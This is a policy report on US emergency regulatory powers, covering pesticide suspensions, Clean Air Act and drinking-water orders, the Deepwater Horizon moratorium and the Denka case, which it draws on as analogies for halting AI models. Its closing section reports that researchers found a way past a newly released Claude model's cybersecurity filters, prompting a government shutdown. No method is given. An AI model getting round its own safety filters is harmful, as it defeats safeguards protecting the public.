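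*Dow* concerned the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and Silvex. EPA had suspended several of their uses, relying largely on a study that linked forest spraying around Alsea, Oregon, to miscarriages. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. Blum* (1979) reports that the court compared the suspension to a temporary restraining order and upheld it. Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) lists the factors that the court told EPA to consider:

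- how serious the harm would be
- how soon it would happen
- how probable it is
- how much the public benefits from the pesticide
- how much information EPA has when it decides

The court asked only whether EPA had considered each factor and had facts to support its conclusions. Other scientists later criticized the methods of the Alsea study. An emergency order can therefore survive in court even if its main evidence turns out to be weak. This is an advantage when time is short but a risk for the company.

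### The order that came too quickly

EPA lost its next major case, over a weedkiller called dinoseb that farmers had used for nearly forty years. In 1986, EPA received studies suggesting that dinoseb could cause birth defects and make men sterile. On October 7, it banned the sale and use of dinoseb nationwide. Several makers asked for a hearing but withdrew their requests ten days after the hearing began. The farmers who used dinoseb had no right to demand a hearing.

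Farmers in the Pacific Northwest challenged the ban on dinoseb in court in April 1987, as the growing season began. They said that nothing else worked on their peas, beans and raspberries, and that the ban would cost growers $39.2 million that year. The trial judge let them use dinoseb under twelve conditions, including no aerial spraying.

Judge Kozinski, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Love v. Thomas*, agreed that EPA had acted arbitrarily. The law required EPA to weigh the pesticide's benefits as well as its risks, but the agency gave its economists about two weeks to study nearly 100 crops. They started with the largest, such as soybeans and peanuts, and had run out of time and staff when they reached peas and beans. They never got to raspberries, although growers in the region produced 95 percent of the commercial crop.

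EPA would have had a good excuse if it had needed to act quickly, but it had about six months to study the northwestern farmers' crops or hold a hearing, because those farmers would not spray until March or April. The main reason for the emergency had been the spraying of potatoes that fall, which was over by the time EPA published the order. Kozinski added that EPA does not have to examine every region's economy first when people's health is in immediate danger.

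The court also rejected the trial judge's twelve conditions. The pesticide law allows a judge to suspend an emergency order or leave it in place, but not to write a different one. This protects the agency's role, but a judge who thinks an order is slightly too broad has two poor options. In an AI case, a judge might want to let hospitals keep using a model while blocking everyone else, but could do so only if the law allowed judges to modify emergency orders.

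According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on January 29, 1988, almost sixteen months after EPA issued the order. The court objected to how EPA had made its decision, and EPA could still remove dinoseb through the normal process. In June 1988, EPA canceled dinoseb's registrations but let farmers use up existing stocks under restrictions.

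### The order that came slowly

EPA prepared its next emergency suspension, of DCPA in August 2024, much more carefully. It consulted the Department of Agriculture and assessed the benefits crop by crop. Growers of dry onions could switch easily, but growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few alternatives and could face significant extra costs. EPA decided that the danger to unborn children outweighed these costs. Fetal rats had shown effects at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, and EPA estimated that some workers were exposed to as much as 2.42. Under the label rules, workers could re-enter a treated field after 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the field remained unsafe for at least 25 days.

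The emergency power was fast, but the process that led to it was slow. In 2013, EPA demanded more than 20 studies from the maker, AMVAC. The thyroid study was due in January 2016, but AMVAC did not submit it until August 2022. EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023 and issued the order 15 months later, more than eight and a half years after the study was due. Waiting for the study took more than six and a half of those years, and EPA spent the rest assessing the danger and discussing remedies with AMVAC.

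EPA finally obtained the thyroid study by making a different threat. In April 2022, it announced that it intended to suspend DCPA's registration because of the missing data, which it could do without proving any danger. AMVAC submitted the study four months later. EPA suspended the registration in August 2023 over other missing studies, then lifted the suspension that November, after AMVAC had supplied enough data. An AI agency might get more use from a similar power to halt a model when a developer fails to submit safety tests, because it would not have to prove that the model was dangerous before it had the evidence to judge.

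In a notice dated August 29, EPA (2024) announced that AMVAC had asked it to cancel the remaining registrations. EPA published the final cancellation order on October 23, according to the docket list on frtracker.app. That was 11 weeks after the emergency order, whereas EPA had expected a contested case to take at least 18 months. The emergency order probably sped this up, because AMVAC could no longer profit from sales while it fought the cancellation.

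### When one accident stops an industry

Each pesticide order covered particular products. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued with other companies.

On June 22, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. He thought the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made the others dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also criticized a department report for giving the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when several of them opposed it.

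The department had a reasonable argument for a broad moratorium. Oil was still pouring into the Gulf, investigators had not established why the well's safety equipment had failed, and the ships needed to fight a second spill were busy with the first. But the department had to connect those facts to the rigs it was stopping. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had a stronger basis, because the planes shared a design and two of them had crashed. An order halting every copy of one AI model after an accident would resemble the grounding. If the order covered every developer's frontier models, it would resemble the moratorium, and the agency would need evidence that the other models had the same flaw or that nobody could contain a second accident.

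On July 12, Interior issued a nearly identical moratorium that gave a longer explanation and defined the banned drilling by type of safety equipment instead of water depth. Interior lifted it in October, seven weeks early. The injunction had interrupted the ban for only 20 days, and companies that expected a new order had little reason to restart their wells.

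## How often the environmental powers were used and how often they worked

EPA has used its emergency powers unevenly. It issued 1,705 Superfund orders between 1982 and 2006, while the fullest list of Clean Air Act emergency actions has 16 entries for 1971 to 2023. Companies nearly always obey Superfund orders. There is much less evidence that EPA acted before people got hurt. For several of the statutes, no reliable count of any kind seems to exist.

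### Sixteen uses of the Clean Air Act power

*Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*, by the legal scholar Adashek, lists 16 uses of section 303, though there may be others that Adashek did not find. In its 1999 guidance, EPA counted only three uses against specific sources since Congress strengthened the power in 1990, and two before that, in 1971 and 1983. Adashek adds two from 1980, when EPA combined section 303 with the waste law. EPA has used the power more often since the 1999 guidance, and nine of the 16 uses date from 2007 or later.

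Adashek describes the most recent entry, against the synthetic-rubber maker Denka, as an order that the company challenged. In fact EPA sued Denka.

The table below adds details from EPA's guidance and, for the Limetree Bay refinery, from the Environmental Protection Network (2025), a group of former EPA staff. "None listed" means these sources mention no illness, though some people may still have become ill.

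| Year | Source of the danger | Harm before EPA acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 23 industrial plants in Birmingham, Alabama (27 in EPA's account) | A study found worse lung function in 30 percent of residents | A court ordered cutbacks, then lifted them when the weather improved |
| 1980 | Stored hazardous chemicals | None listed | EPA order; result not listed |
| 1980 | Stored pesticides | None listed | EPA order; result not listed |
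| 1983 | Asbestos at a mine in Globe, Arizona | None listed | A court ordered former owners to stop the releases |
| 1994 | Minerec chemical plant, Arizona | Hydrogen sulfide put people in the hospital | Shutdown, then limited production with monitors |
| 1997 | Shallow Water refinery | Children played in asbestos; no illness listed | EPA ordered all activity to cease |
| 1997 | Trinity American foam plant, North Carolina | Severe headaches, chest pain and dizziness | Shutdown until EPA approved a safety plan |
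| 2007 | PennTex oil field | None listed | Lawsuit, then settlement |
| 2008 | G-I Holdings asbestos mine | Hikers and riders stirred up asbestos; no illness listed | Lawsuit to restrict access; result not listed |
| 2011 | Detroit's sewage department | None listed | Agreed order to control hydrogen sulfide |
| 2014 | RBF Frozen Desserts | None listed | EPA ordered the company to remove ammonia and make repairs |
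| 2017 | SH Bell | Record manganese levels in the air; no illness listed | Lawsuit, then settlement |
| 2019 | Total Petroleum, Puerto Rico | None listed | EPA ordered the company to stop filling faulty tanks and repair them |
| 2021 | New-Indy paper mill, South Carolina | None listed | EPA order, lawsuit, then settlement with a $1.1 million penalty |
| 2021 | Limetree Bay refinery, St. Croix | Many residents fell ill, and some needed medical care | EPA ordered a shutdown |
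| 2023 | Denka, Louisiana | Exposure to a likely carcinogen; no illness listed | Lawsuit, which the government later dropped |

EPA ordered a complete shutdown four times. Three of those orders came after people had fallen ill, although EPA's lawyers believe the statute lets the agency act earlier. In the fourth case, at the Shallow Water refinery, EPA found children playing in the asbestos.

The frozen-dessert case is the clearest example of EPA acting before a release. The company had about 2,000 pounds of ammonia in a freezer system that needed repairs, and Adashek mentions no leak. Of the 16 cases, this one most resembles stopping an AI model before publication. The order was also easy to write, because the company could remove the ammonia and fix the freezers without giving up its product.

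### Waste sites

The federal government used the waste law, RCRA, heavily in its early years. By August 1981, according to Trilling, it had filed 61 suits under RCRA, 59 of which alleged an imminent and substantial endangerment under section 7003. It asked courts to order fences around sites, studies of the contamination, removal of drums and long-term monitoring. EPA thought at the time that hundreds of the 30,000 hazardous-waste sites it had identified might be endangerments, so the suits covered only a minority of those hundreds.

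Trilling counted how many suits the government filed, not how many it won. There appears to be no reliable later total for section 7003 suits, or for the orders EPA has been able to issue on its own since 1980. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a success rate.

The same is true of citizen suits. Plaintiffs won the cases about the Vermont marsh, chromium in Jersey City and mercury in the Penobscot River. They lost against the Connecticut gun club, Black & Decker and the former owners of the Kentucky Fried Chicken site. The split is even only because of which cases happened to become important precedents. Many suits settle or end without a published opinion, and no study appears to have tracked a full set of them to the end.

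Superfund has much better figures, because General Electric's experts analyzed EPA's database for the company's lawsuit. EPA issued its 1,705 orders to more than 5,400 companies and other parties, which Bates works out at about six orders a month. Fowler (2011), in *Giving PRPs Their Due*, puts the total cost of the work at more than $5 billion. (PRPs are "potentially responsible parties," the law's term for suspected polluters, and Fowler represented General Electric.)

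About 96.5 percent of recipients complied over the whole period, as did 95.4 percent of the 1,638 most recent recipients. Those who refused did not always face large penalties. Bates cites one case in which a judge set a penalty of $100 a day and another in which it was $750 a day with no punitive damages. Two other defendants, who barely contested the government's claims, had to pay what EPA asked.

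### Drinking water

EPA uses its emergency drinking-water power routinely in some places. Minter and Hicks (2020), in *Region 8 Emergency Administrative Orders under Section 1431 of the SDWA*, count 58 orders in one of EPA's ten regions from fiscal year 2016 through 2020, with between 7 and 17 each year. But Moorman (2017), then a recent law graduate, argues in *A Greater Sense of Urgency* that EPA rarely uses the power, and suggests that some officials may not know they have it. Moorman relies on several large failures, including the lead crisis in Flint, Michigan.

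All 58 orders concerned Wyoming or tribal land, where EPA supervises water systems directly. Nearly every other state runs its own program, and EPA steps in there only when state and local authorities have not protected people. Direct supervision probably explains much of the difference between Moorman's account and the regional figures, because EPA staff in Wyoming hear about problems first and do not have to decide whether a state is doing enough.

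EPA can also use these powers quickly. After a laboratory, a water operator or a resident reports a problem, EPA contacts the operator and state officials and usually issues the order the same day. The operator then has 24 hours to tell EPA that it intends to comply. At a summer camp that hosted 400 children a week, tests found *E. coli* in the well water. The camp brought in other water for the season and later installed disinfection equipment. In another case, vandals dumped an unknown substance into a small town's water, and EPA ordered residents not to use the water.

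Most of these recipients wanted help. One town of about 600 people, which had never dealt with a water emergency, sent EPA a thank-you note after the order helped it handle a broken water main. An AI developer ordered to withdraw its best product is unlikely to welcome the order, so the Wyoming record is weak evidence of whether such a company would cooperate.

National data are poor. EPA's *SDWA Enforcement Environmental Results*, a web page archived in 2008, lists 29 orders against public water systems "over the past five years" but does not specify the years. EPA still uses the power outside Wyoming. In November, EPA (2024) announced an emergency order against the Havasu Water Company in Southern California after repeated outages.

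### Pesticides and two powers that EPA hardly uses

EPA appears to have issued four emergency pesticide suspensions. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the order against 2,4,5-T and Silvex was the first. The Genetic Literacy Project describes a second, against the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1983, as the last before 2024, but EPA also suspended about 300 dinoseb products in 1986. The fourth was the 2024 DCPA order. This count leaves out suspensions for missing data, which EPA has used repeatedly, according to Crowell & Moring.

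At least one of the four orders followed reports of harm. According to GAO (1980), Congress's auditing agency, EPA began investigating 2,4,5-T and Silvex in 1978 after receiving a letter that blamed them for miscarriages in eight women.

When the Ninth Circuit rejected the dinoseb order, it also ruled that farmers could challenge such an order even after the manufacturers had stopped contesting it. Farmworkers and their organizations asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling because they feared it would discourage EPA from using the power. In 1989 the Justice Department called this fear speculative but conceded that the ruling might sometimes have "a chilling effect." EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for 35 years. The ruling may have discouraged EPA, as the farmworkers feared, but manufacturers may also have withdrawn some dangerous pesticides before EPA needed to suspend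 them.

EPA has almost never used the emergency powers in the Clean Water Act and TSCA, though no reliable count of uses exists for either. Because both powers require a lawsuit, EPA can often deal with the same pollution more easily through a Superfund or drinking-water order.

### Obtaining an order, stopping the activity and preventing harm

The first measure of success, whether the government got its order, is useful mainly for lawsuits and for orders that a court later reviewed, because an agency that issues its own orders always gets them. The results in those cases are mixed. Judges upheld one pesticide suspension and rejected another. They upheld the drinking-water order against Trinity but not the one against W.R. Grace. The government won a preliminary injunction over one of the Indiana waste sites but failed to get one over Price's Landfill. These cases are too few and too unusual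 to give a success rate.

The second measure is whether the activity stopped, and none of the statutes has a reliable rate for that. Superfund's 96.5 percent compliance rate is the best figure for any of the powers, but it mostly doesn't measure stopping, because many of the orders made companies clean up old waste, sometimes decades after the dumping had ended. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA ordered four complete shutdowns and halted the filling of storage tanks in a fifth case, while most of the other polluters could keep operating with new controls. Under a drinking-water order, the water usually keeps running while the operator warns customers and makes repairs.

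There is even less evidence on the third measure, whether the activity stopped before it caused serious harm. In at least four of the 16 Clean Air Act cases, some harm had already occurred, including hospital visits at Minerec. In the others it is hard to tell. If EPA reduces people's exposure to a carcinogen, nobody can later identify who would otherwise have developed cancer.

Superfund orders generally come too late to count as emergency protection. A typical order came eight years after discovery, and Bates accepted an estimate that compliance then took three years on average, for a total of roughly eleven years from discovery to completion. EPA may have cleaned up the most urgent hazards itself in the meantime. The same-day orders in Wyoming are the best evidence that EPA can act in time, but there are no figures for how many people had already drunk contaminated water.

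### Why a high success rate misleads

Suppose 100 factories are endangering their neighbors and EPA orders ten of them to stop. If all ten obey, EPA has a compliance rate of 100 percent, yet 90 of the dangers remain. EPA also chooses the ten, and it will tend to choose those against which it has the strongest evidence. Before a typical Superfund order, EPA spends years investigating the site and negotiating with the companies, whose lawyers can point out mistakes, so it has many chances to drop a weak case.

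Settlements make the figures harder to interpret. EPA prefers to settle Superfund cases and normally issues an order only when negotiations fail, so the count of orders leaves out companies that agreed to do the work. Four of the Clean Air Act cases also ended in agreements. A settlement can protect people just as well as an order, but it doesn't show whether EPA could have proved the danger in court.

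The threat of an emergency order can also work, but counts of orders don't include threats. In Philadelphia, EPA used the possibility of an emergency order to persuade the city's health department to act on lead in school drinking water. The health department then issued its own order to the schools.

Few orders get an independent review, so mistakes may go unnoticed. General Electric identified only five mistaken Superfund orders after years of collecting evidence. One told a company to clean up a site that it had never owned or operated. Another went to General Electric in Rome, Georgia, although the company had already negotiated a cleanup with the state. Only one company had won a final judgment making the government reimburse its costs. Bates inferred from the shortage of proven errors that EPA rarely makes them, whereas Fowler blames the statute for making review so difficult. Bates's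 view has some support, since thousands of companies had a financial reason to seek their money back, but a company that has already spent three years on a cleanup may prefer absorbing the cost of a small mistake to paying for a lawsuit.

The biggest gap in the figures is that they leave out dangers EPA never acted on. Moorman argues that EPA should have used its emergency power when lead contaminated the water in Washington, D.C., between 2000 and 2004, and when farm runoff polluted drinking water in Kewaunee County, Wisconsin. EPA issued no emergency order in either case. The EPA Office of Inspector General found in *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan, Demonstrates a Need to Clarify EPA Authority* (2016) that EPA had enough information to issue an emergency order in Flint seven months before it did. If EPA had never issued that order, the count would leave out Flint, and EPA's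 record would look slightly better.

Ordinary enforcement figures give a rough sense of how often regulators leave violations unaddressed. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found in EPA data that only 12 percent of facilities with air pollution violations, and 2 percent of those with water pollution violations, faced any enforcement action over the previous year. EPA also listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations dating back more than 34 months. A violation is not necessarily an endangerment, so these figures don't measure how many emergencies EPA missed.

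Perez's study of AI incidents includes the cases in which nobody issued an order, so it largely avoids this problem. That is partly why its success rate for courts and agencies, about 8 percent, is so far below Superfund's 96.5 percent.

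## How quickly the powers worked in four cases

Federal officials got an emergency order against the steel mills and foundries of Birmingham, Alabama, in about two days, but took more than seven years to sue a rubber plant in Louisiana. Those two cases and a third, about a refinery on St. Croix, arose under section 303 of the Clean Air Act. The fourth, in Flint, Michigan, arose under the drinking-water law. These cases became famous, so they are probably not typical. They are more useful for learning what speeds up or slows down an order than for estimating how long one usually takes.

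### Birmingham, November 1971

Birmingham lies in a valley where a layer of warm air, called an inversion, can trap factory smoke near the ground. Doctors had complained about the air for years. In April 1970, a local lung specialist called emphysema "a disease we built for ourselves," according to Bham Now's *Smoke City* (2017). Alabama passed a clean-air law in early 1971, but Governor George Wallace delayed appointing the commission meant to enforce it.

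An inversion settled over the city on the night of Monday, November 15, and Time reported that the sky turned reddish-brown. Federal regulations already set three levels of soot and dust in the air at which officials should respond: an "alert" at 375 micrograms per cubic meter, a "warning" at 625, and an "emergency" at 875 if the level was likely to last at least 12 hours. On Tuesday, the county health department measured 722 and 771. It wrote to 23 companies and suggested an overall cut of about 60 percent. Many of the smaller companies took some action, but the largest, which produced 70 percent of the pollution, mostly ignored the letter.

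Readings were still above 700 on Wednesday, and neither the county nor the state had the legal power to force a cut. Early that evening, EPA asked the Justice Department to go to court. Walpole (1974), who represented the department in the case, describes what happened next in *Another Look at the Air Pollution Crisis in Birmingham*. Lawyers wrote the court papers in five or six hours and attached three sworn statements. A county official gave the readings, a meteorologist predicted at least one more day of trapped air, and a doctor explained that two days above 700 would endanger a significant part of the population.

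At about 1:00 a.m. on Thursday, the lawyers took the papers to Judge Sam Pointer's home. He signed a temporary restraining order without hearing from the companies. Between 2:30 and 5:00 a.m., the lawyers called all 23 companies, using the phone book to find some of the numbers. The order required the plants to stop nearly all their emissions, but gave them several hours to wind down without damaging equipment. U.S. Steel, for example, had to stop feeding its open-hearth furnaces but could keep them hot.

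The plants shut down for a day, according to *A Toast To Clean Air*, an account by the local environmental group GASP. Then it rained, the inversion began to move, and the reading fell to 217. At a hearing on Friday morning, the government asked Pointer to lift the order, which had lasted about 32 hours. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the order rather than the rain. The order also did nothing about the smoke that people in Birmingham breathed in ordinary weeks.

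Doug Rendleman, a law professor whom Walpole quotes, accepted that the law authorized the order and that 48 hours above 700 would cause some deaths. But he thought the main legal problem was that the companies had no notice. If they had been at the judge's house, they could have corrected factual mistakes and helped word the order. Walpole replied that the same 23 companies had received the county's letter that week. The lack of notice seems acceptable here because the companies had a hearing the next morning, but it would be much harder to justify for an order that lasted weeks.

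### Flint, 2014 to 2016

In April 2014, Flint stopped buying water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. The city did not treat the river water properly, so it corroded old pipes and picked up lead. By February 2015, residents were complaining about the water's smell and color, and tests had found lead above federal standards, according to EURweb's summary of a later report by EPA's inspector general.

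The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had the authority and information to issue an emergency order by June 2015. EPA issued the order on January 21, 2016. The drinking-water law allows such an order only if state and local authorities have not acted to protect people, and EPA's regional office thought that Michigan's involvement ruled out an order. The inspector general considered this a misreading because an inadequate state response does not count as acting to protect people.

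EPA's defense of its timing is weak. EPA Administrator Gina McCarthy told Congress in March 2016 that Michigan's environmental department had shut EPA's staff out, although she regretted "missed opportunities." After the inspector general's findings, a spokeswoman said EPA had acted "as soon as it became apparent" that the city and state were failing, according to Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner* (2016). But if the state was keeping EPA out while lead levels were high, EPA had reason to doubt the state's response and could have ordered water testing while it found out more.

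The city had switched back to Detroit's water in October 2015, three months before the order, but the damaged pipes were still releasing lead, so EPA could not end the danger by stopping one activity. It ordered the city and state to improve treatment, test the water and publish the results. In March 2016, residents were still asking a federal judge for "reliable access to safe drinking water," in a motion published by the ACLU of Michigan (2016). They won a preliminary injunction that November.

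EPA lifted its order on May 19, 2025, more than nine years after issuing it, according to Water Online's *EPA Lifts 2016 Emergency Order On Drinking Water In Flint, Michigan* (2025). By then the city had studied how to control corrosion, built a backup pipeline and trained more operators, and EPA had contributed over $100 million, according to the City of Flint's *EPA Lifts 2016 Emergency Order on Drinking Water*. The long repair has little bearing on AI, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than a city can rebuild a water system. The seven-month delay is more relevant, because a similar delay could occur wherever two governments share responsibility and each can wait for the other.

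Almost two years after the inspector general's alert, EPA (2018) issued new guidance for its staff. The guidance covers the role of state and local authorities and gives examples of information that can support an order.

### Limetree Bay, 2021

The Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, restarted in February 2021 after almost nine years idle. On February 4, a flare, which is supposed to burn off waste gas, sprayed droplets of oil over a nearby neighborhood. Many families on the island drink rainwater collected from their roofs. In April and early May, sulfurous fumes made people ill, and some schools closed. EPA found that the refinery was not running five sulfur dioxide monitors that the agency thought the refinery's permit required. On May 12, another flare failure sprayed oil on homes, and the company suspended operations.

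EPA issued its emergency order on May 14, two days after the last accident but 99 days after the first. The company had already shut the refinery down, so the order prevented it from restarting until it had dealt with the problems. EPA might reasonably have treated the February accident as a one-time failure during a difficult restart. That view is harder to defend by late April, when people were getting sick and the monitors that could have measured their exposure were not running.

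Under section 303, the order would have lapsed on July 13 unless the government sued, which it did on July 12. Limetree agreed to keep following the order's main requirements while the case was on hold. The company had announced in June it was suspending its plans to restart the refinery, and it filed for bankruptcy on the day of the lawsuit. Another company later bought the refinery. The case went well by two of the report's measures, because EPA got its order and the refinery stayed closed. But residents had already been harmed, and both the order and money problems kept the refinery from reopening.

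### Denka before the lawsuit

The Denka plant in St. John the Baptist Parish, Louisiana, was the only one in the United States that made neoprene, the synthetic rubber used in wetsuits. Denka, a Japanese-owned company, took it over from DuPont in November 2015. Making neoprene releases chloroprene, a gas that EPA had classified as a likely human carcinogen in 2010. EPA estimated that breathing an average of 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter for 70 years would add 1 in 10,000 to a person's chance of getting cancer.

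Denka Performance Elastomer (2023), a brief asking the judge to rule for the company without a trial, reconstructed EPA's delay from the agency's emails and testimony. By December 2015, EPA had data that put the risk near the plant above 1 in 10,000. It began monitoring the air in May 2016, and an EPA email that August put the lifetime risk in the nearby town of LaPlace at about 1 in 1,000. EPA and the Justice Department were already discussing a section 303 case.

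In January 2017, Denka agreed with Louisiana to cut its emissions by 85 percent from their 2014 level, and EPA decided that an emergency order was "not the path forward." The main new equipment, which burns off the gas, was fully working by March 2018. The agreement achieved a large reduction in about 14 months, but EPA knew it would not bring the level in the air down to 0.2 micrograms. A law professor asked EPA to use section 303 in November 2017, and local activists petitioned for it in May 2021. EPA did not sue until February 28, 2023.

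### The dispute over Denka's cancer risk

The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2023) relied mostly on Denka's own monitors. Between April 2018 and January 2023, average chloroprene levels ranged from 0.41 micrograms per cubic meter across the Mississippi River to 2.89 near the homes just west of the plant. EPA's estimate treats risk as proportional to exposure, so 2.89 micrograms means a lifetime cancer risk of about 14 in 10,000. Young children are more vulnerable because their cells divide faster. A baby living where the readings were highest would reach the acceptable lifetime risk in about two years. More than 300 children went to an elementary school half a mile from the plant.

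The government did not accuse Denka of violating its permit. It relied only on the danger, as section 303 allows.

Denka put the risk at 5 in 10,000 for someone who breathed the air near the plant all day for 70 years. It used the government's formula with newer readings. The worst monitor averaged 1.08 micrograms over the latest year, and at a risk of 1 in 10,000 for every 0.2 micrograms, that gives 5.4 in 10,000. Denka's figure is the better guide to what an order could still prevent, while the government's more closely reflects what residents had been breathing. Their exposure before 2018 was even higher.

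Denka added that about one American in three gets cancer anyway, so its emissions would raise a person's risk only from 3,333 to 3,338 in 10,000. Almost any single source of pollution would look small by this comparison. Denka's stronger point was that EPA itself, in a proposed rule on chemical plants, had estimated that the company's emissions would cause 0.06 cancers a year, or about one every 17 years. At that rate, waiting two years for new controls would cause roughly an eighth of a case. The government replied that the risk to each neighbor mattered, especially to children, and that this risk had been building up for decades.

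The company also argued that Congress had meant EPA to deal with this kind of risk through ordinary rules. In 1989, EPA had used rulemaking, without declaring an emergency, for plants that posed a risk of 60 or 70 in 10,000. In March 2023, the agency estimated that 14 million people in 60 urban areas faced a risk above 1 in 10,000 from air pollution. The company reasoned that if that level of risk was an emergency at Denka, it was also an emergency in many other places.

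EPA's proposed rule made the government's position more awkward. The proposal was published two months after the lawsuit began and would have given Denka two years to install controls. The Clean Air Act permits such an extension only if steps are taken to protect people from "imminent endangerment" in the meantime, and EPA proposed none. Denka called this an admission that there was no emergency. The government answered that the proposal did not address whether there was an emergency, and that section 303 applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the act. The final rule, issued in 2024, gave Denka only 90 days.

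The two sides also disputed the science behind the 0.2 figure. EPA had derived it from tumors in female mice of one strain, the most sensitive animals in the study. The official who ran EPA's assessment program testified that the agency did not know how closely those mice matched humans. EPA uses the most sensitive animal as a precaution when it lacks better data, and outside reviewers had supported its conclusions about chloroprene. But Denka argued that a cautious upper estimate shows only that there might be an endangerment, and that section 303 applies only when pollution "is presenting" one.

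No court ruled on these questions. Earlier cases gave the government good support for treating a slow-acting carcinogen as an imminent danger. The government's request for immediate relief was less convincing after it had waited seven years and emissions had been cut by 85 percent. But the people living near the plant were not responsible for the delay, and it is not evidence that the air was safe.

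### Two years without a ruling

On March 20, 2023, the government asked for a preliminary injunction. The Justice Department's *United States Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against Denka Performance Elastomer* says the request was for "significant pollution controls." Denka said the government's final aim was to close the plant until it could meet the 0.2 level.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC* describes what happened to the motion. Judge Carl Barbier was due to consider it on June 14. Denka wanted time to question the government's experts, and a magistrate judge let it take sworn testimony from four of them. Barbier moved the date to August 23, then to September 6 at the government's own request. On September 27, he decided to combine the preliminary injunction hearing with the full trial. This avoided hearing the same experts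 twice but meant there would be no ruling before trial.

The trial planned for March 2024 never took place. EPA published its final rule that May, and Denka asked the court to pause the case to see whether the rule had made the lawsuit unnecessary. In September, the government asked to reopen the case because residents were still breathing the gas. On March 7, 2025, the new Trump administration asked to drop the lawsuit, and the case ended on March 10, after the motion had been pending for almost two years.

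The new administration linked its decision to its campaign against diversity programs. It objected that the Biden administration had presented the case as part of an effort to help "overburdened communities," which it identified partly by race. That objection concerns how EPA chose the case, not whether the chloroprene was dangerous.

Denka then sought at least two more years to comply with the 2024 rule. It said it had not been prudent to start the work while the government was trying to shut the plant, so by its account the emergency lawsuit had delayed the ordinary controls. In May 2025, two months after the government dropped the lawsuit, Denka suspended neoprene production indefinitely, which stopped the emissions from production. It cited weak demand and rising costs, including the cost of pollution controls.

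### What made the difference

| Case | First warning | Legal action | Time between them | When the activity stopped | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | November 16, 1971: soot and dust passed the warning level | Restraining order, November 18, 1971 | 2 days | November 18, for about a day | At least two days of hazardous air, after years of heavy pollution |
| Flint | February 2015: lead above federal standards | EPA order, January 21, 2016 | About 11 months; 7 from the date the inspector general chose | The city gave up river water in October 2015, but lead remained a problem | Many residents exposed to lead |
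| Limetree Bay | February 4, 2021: oil fell on homes | EPA order, May 14, 2021 | 99 days | May 12, when the company suspended operations | Many residents ill; oil on homes |
| Denka | December 2015: EPA data showed a raised cancer risk | Lawsuit, February 28, 2023; injunction motion, March 20, 2023 | More than 7 years | May 2025, when the company suspended production | Raised cancer risk; no individual case traced to the plant |

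The intervals depend on what counts as the first warning. If the doctors' complaints in 1970 count, Birmingham's interval would be at least 19 months.

Visible harm helped the powers work quickly, but it was not enough. The smog in Birmingham and the oil on St. Croix were both obvious, yet EPA waited through three more months of trouble on St. Croix. Flint's residents could see and smell that something was wrong with their water. Chloroprene is colorless, and any cancer it causes looks like other cancers, so Denka's neighbors had to rely on monitors and statistics. An AI model that can help someone build a weapon is more like chloroprene, because the danger may show up only in test results until someone uses the model that way.

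A threshold saves time only if everyone knows beforehand what will happen when it is crossed. In Birmingham, the regulations already called for drastic action at 625, so when the reading reached 771, officials did not have to debate whether it was high. They still needed a doctor to explain why two days above 700 was dangerous, because the official emergency level was 875. At Denka, readings exceeded EPA's figure of 0.2 from the start. But EPA had set that figure for long-term regulation, and in 2019 it had told Louisiana that the 1-in-10,000 risk level was not a "bright line" for safety. The parties could therefore spend years arguing about whether readings above 0.2 were an emergency.

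The fastest order in these cases came from a judge, not an agency. In Denka's case there was no order. EPA had to go to court in 1971, because Congress did not let it issue its own orders under section 303 until 1977. Pointer could act overnight because his order would mean only a day or two of lost production, with a hearing to follow. Barbier was asked to order expensive, lasting changes on disputed science, and it was reasonable to let Denka question the experts. He could have ordered cheaper interim measures while that went on. A judge who closes a plant overnight on uncertain evidence may also see the order suspended within two days, as happened in *Reserve Mining*.

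EPA could have tried issuing its own 60-day order against Denka, but after so long it would have struggled to argue that a lawsuit was too slow. The earlier negotiations had produced most of the reduction in emissions, but they had also given Denka its best evidence that there was no emergency. An agency that spent months discussing safeguards with an AI developer could face the same argument if the talks failed. It could protect itself by getting the developer to agree at the start that the talks would not count against a later order.

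Politics affected all four cases to some degree, and Denka's the most. EPA considered an emergency case under Obama, decided against one in the last days of that administration, left the matter alone under Trump, sued under Biden and dropped the suit when Trump returned. Nobody else could take over the case, because section 303, unlike RCRA, does not let private citizens sue over an endangerment.

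## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop two AI models, one already open to the public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Congress wrote the law to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, not to deal with unsafe products.

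### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way past the model's cybersecurity filters. According to the podcast ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive called the administration on Thursday, June 11. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

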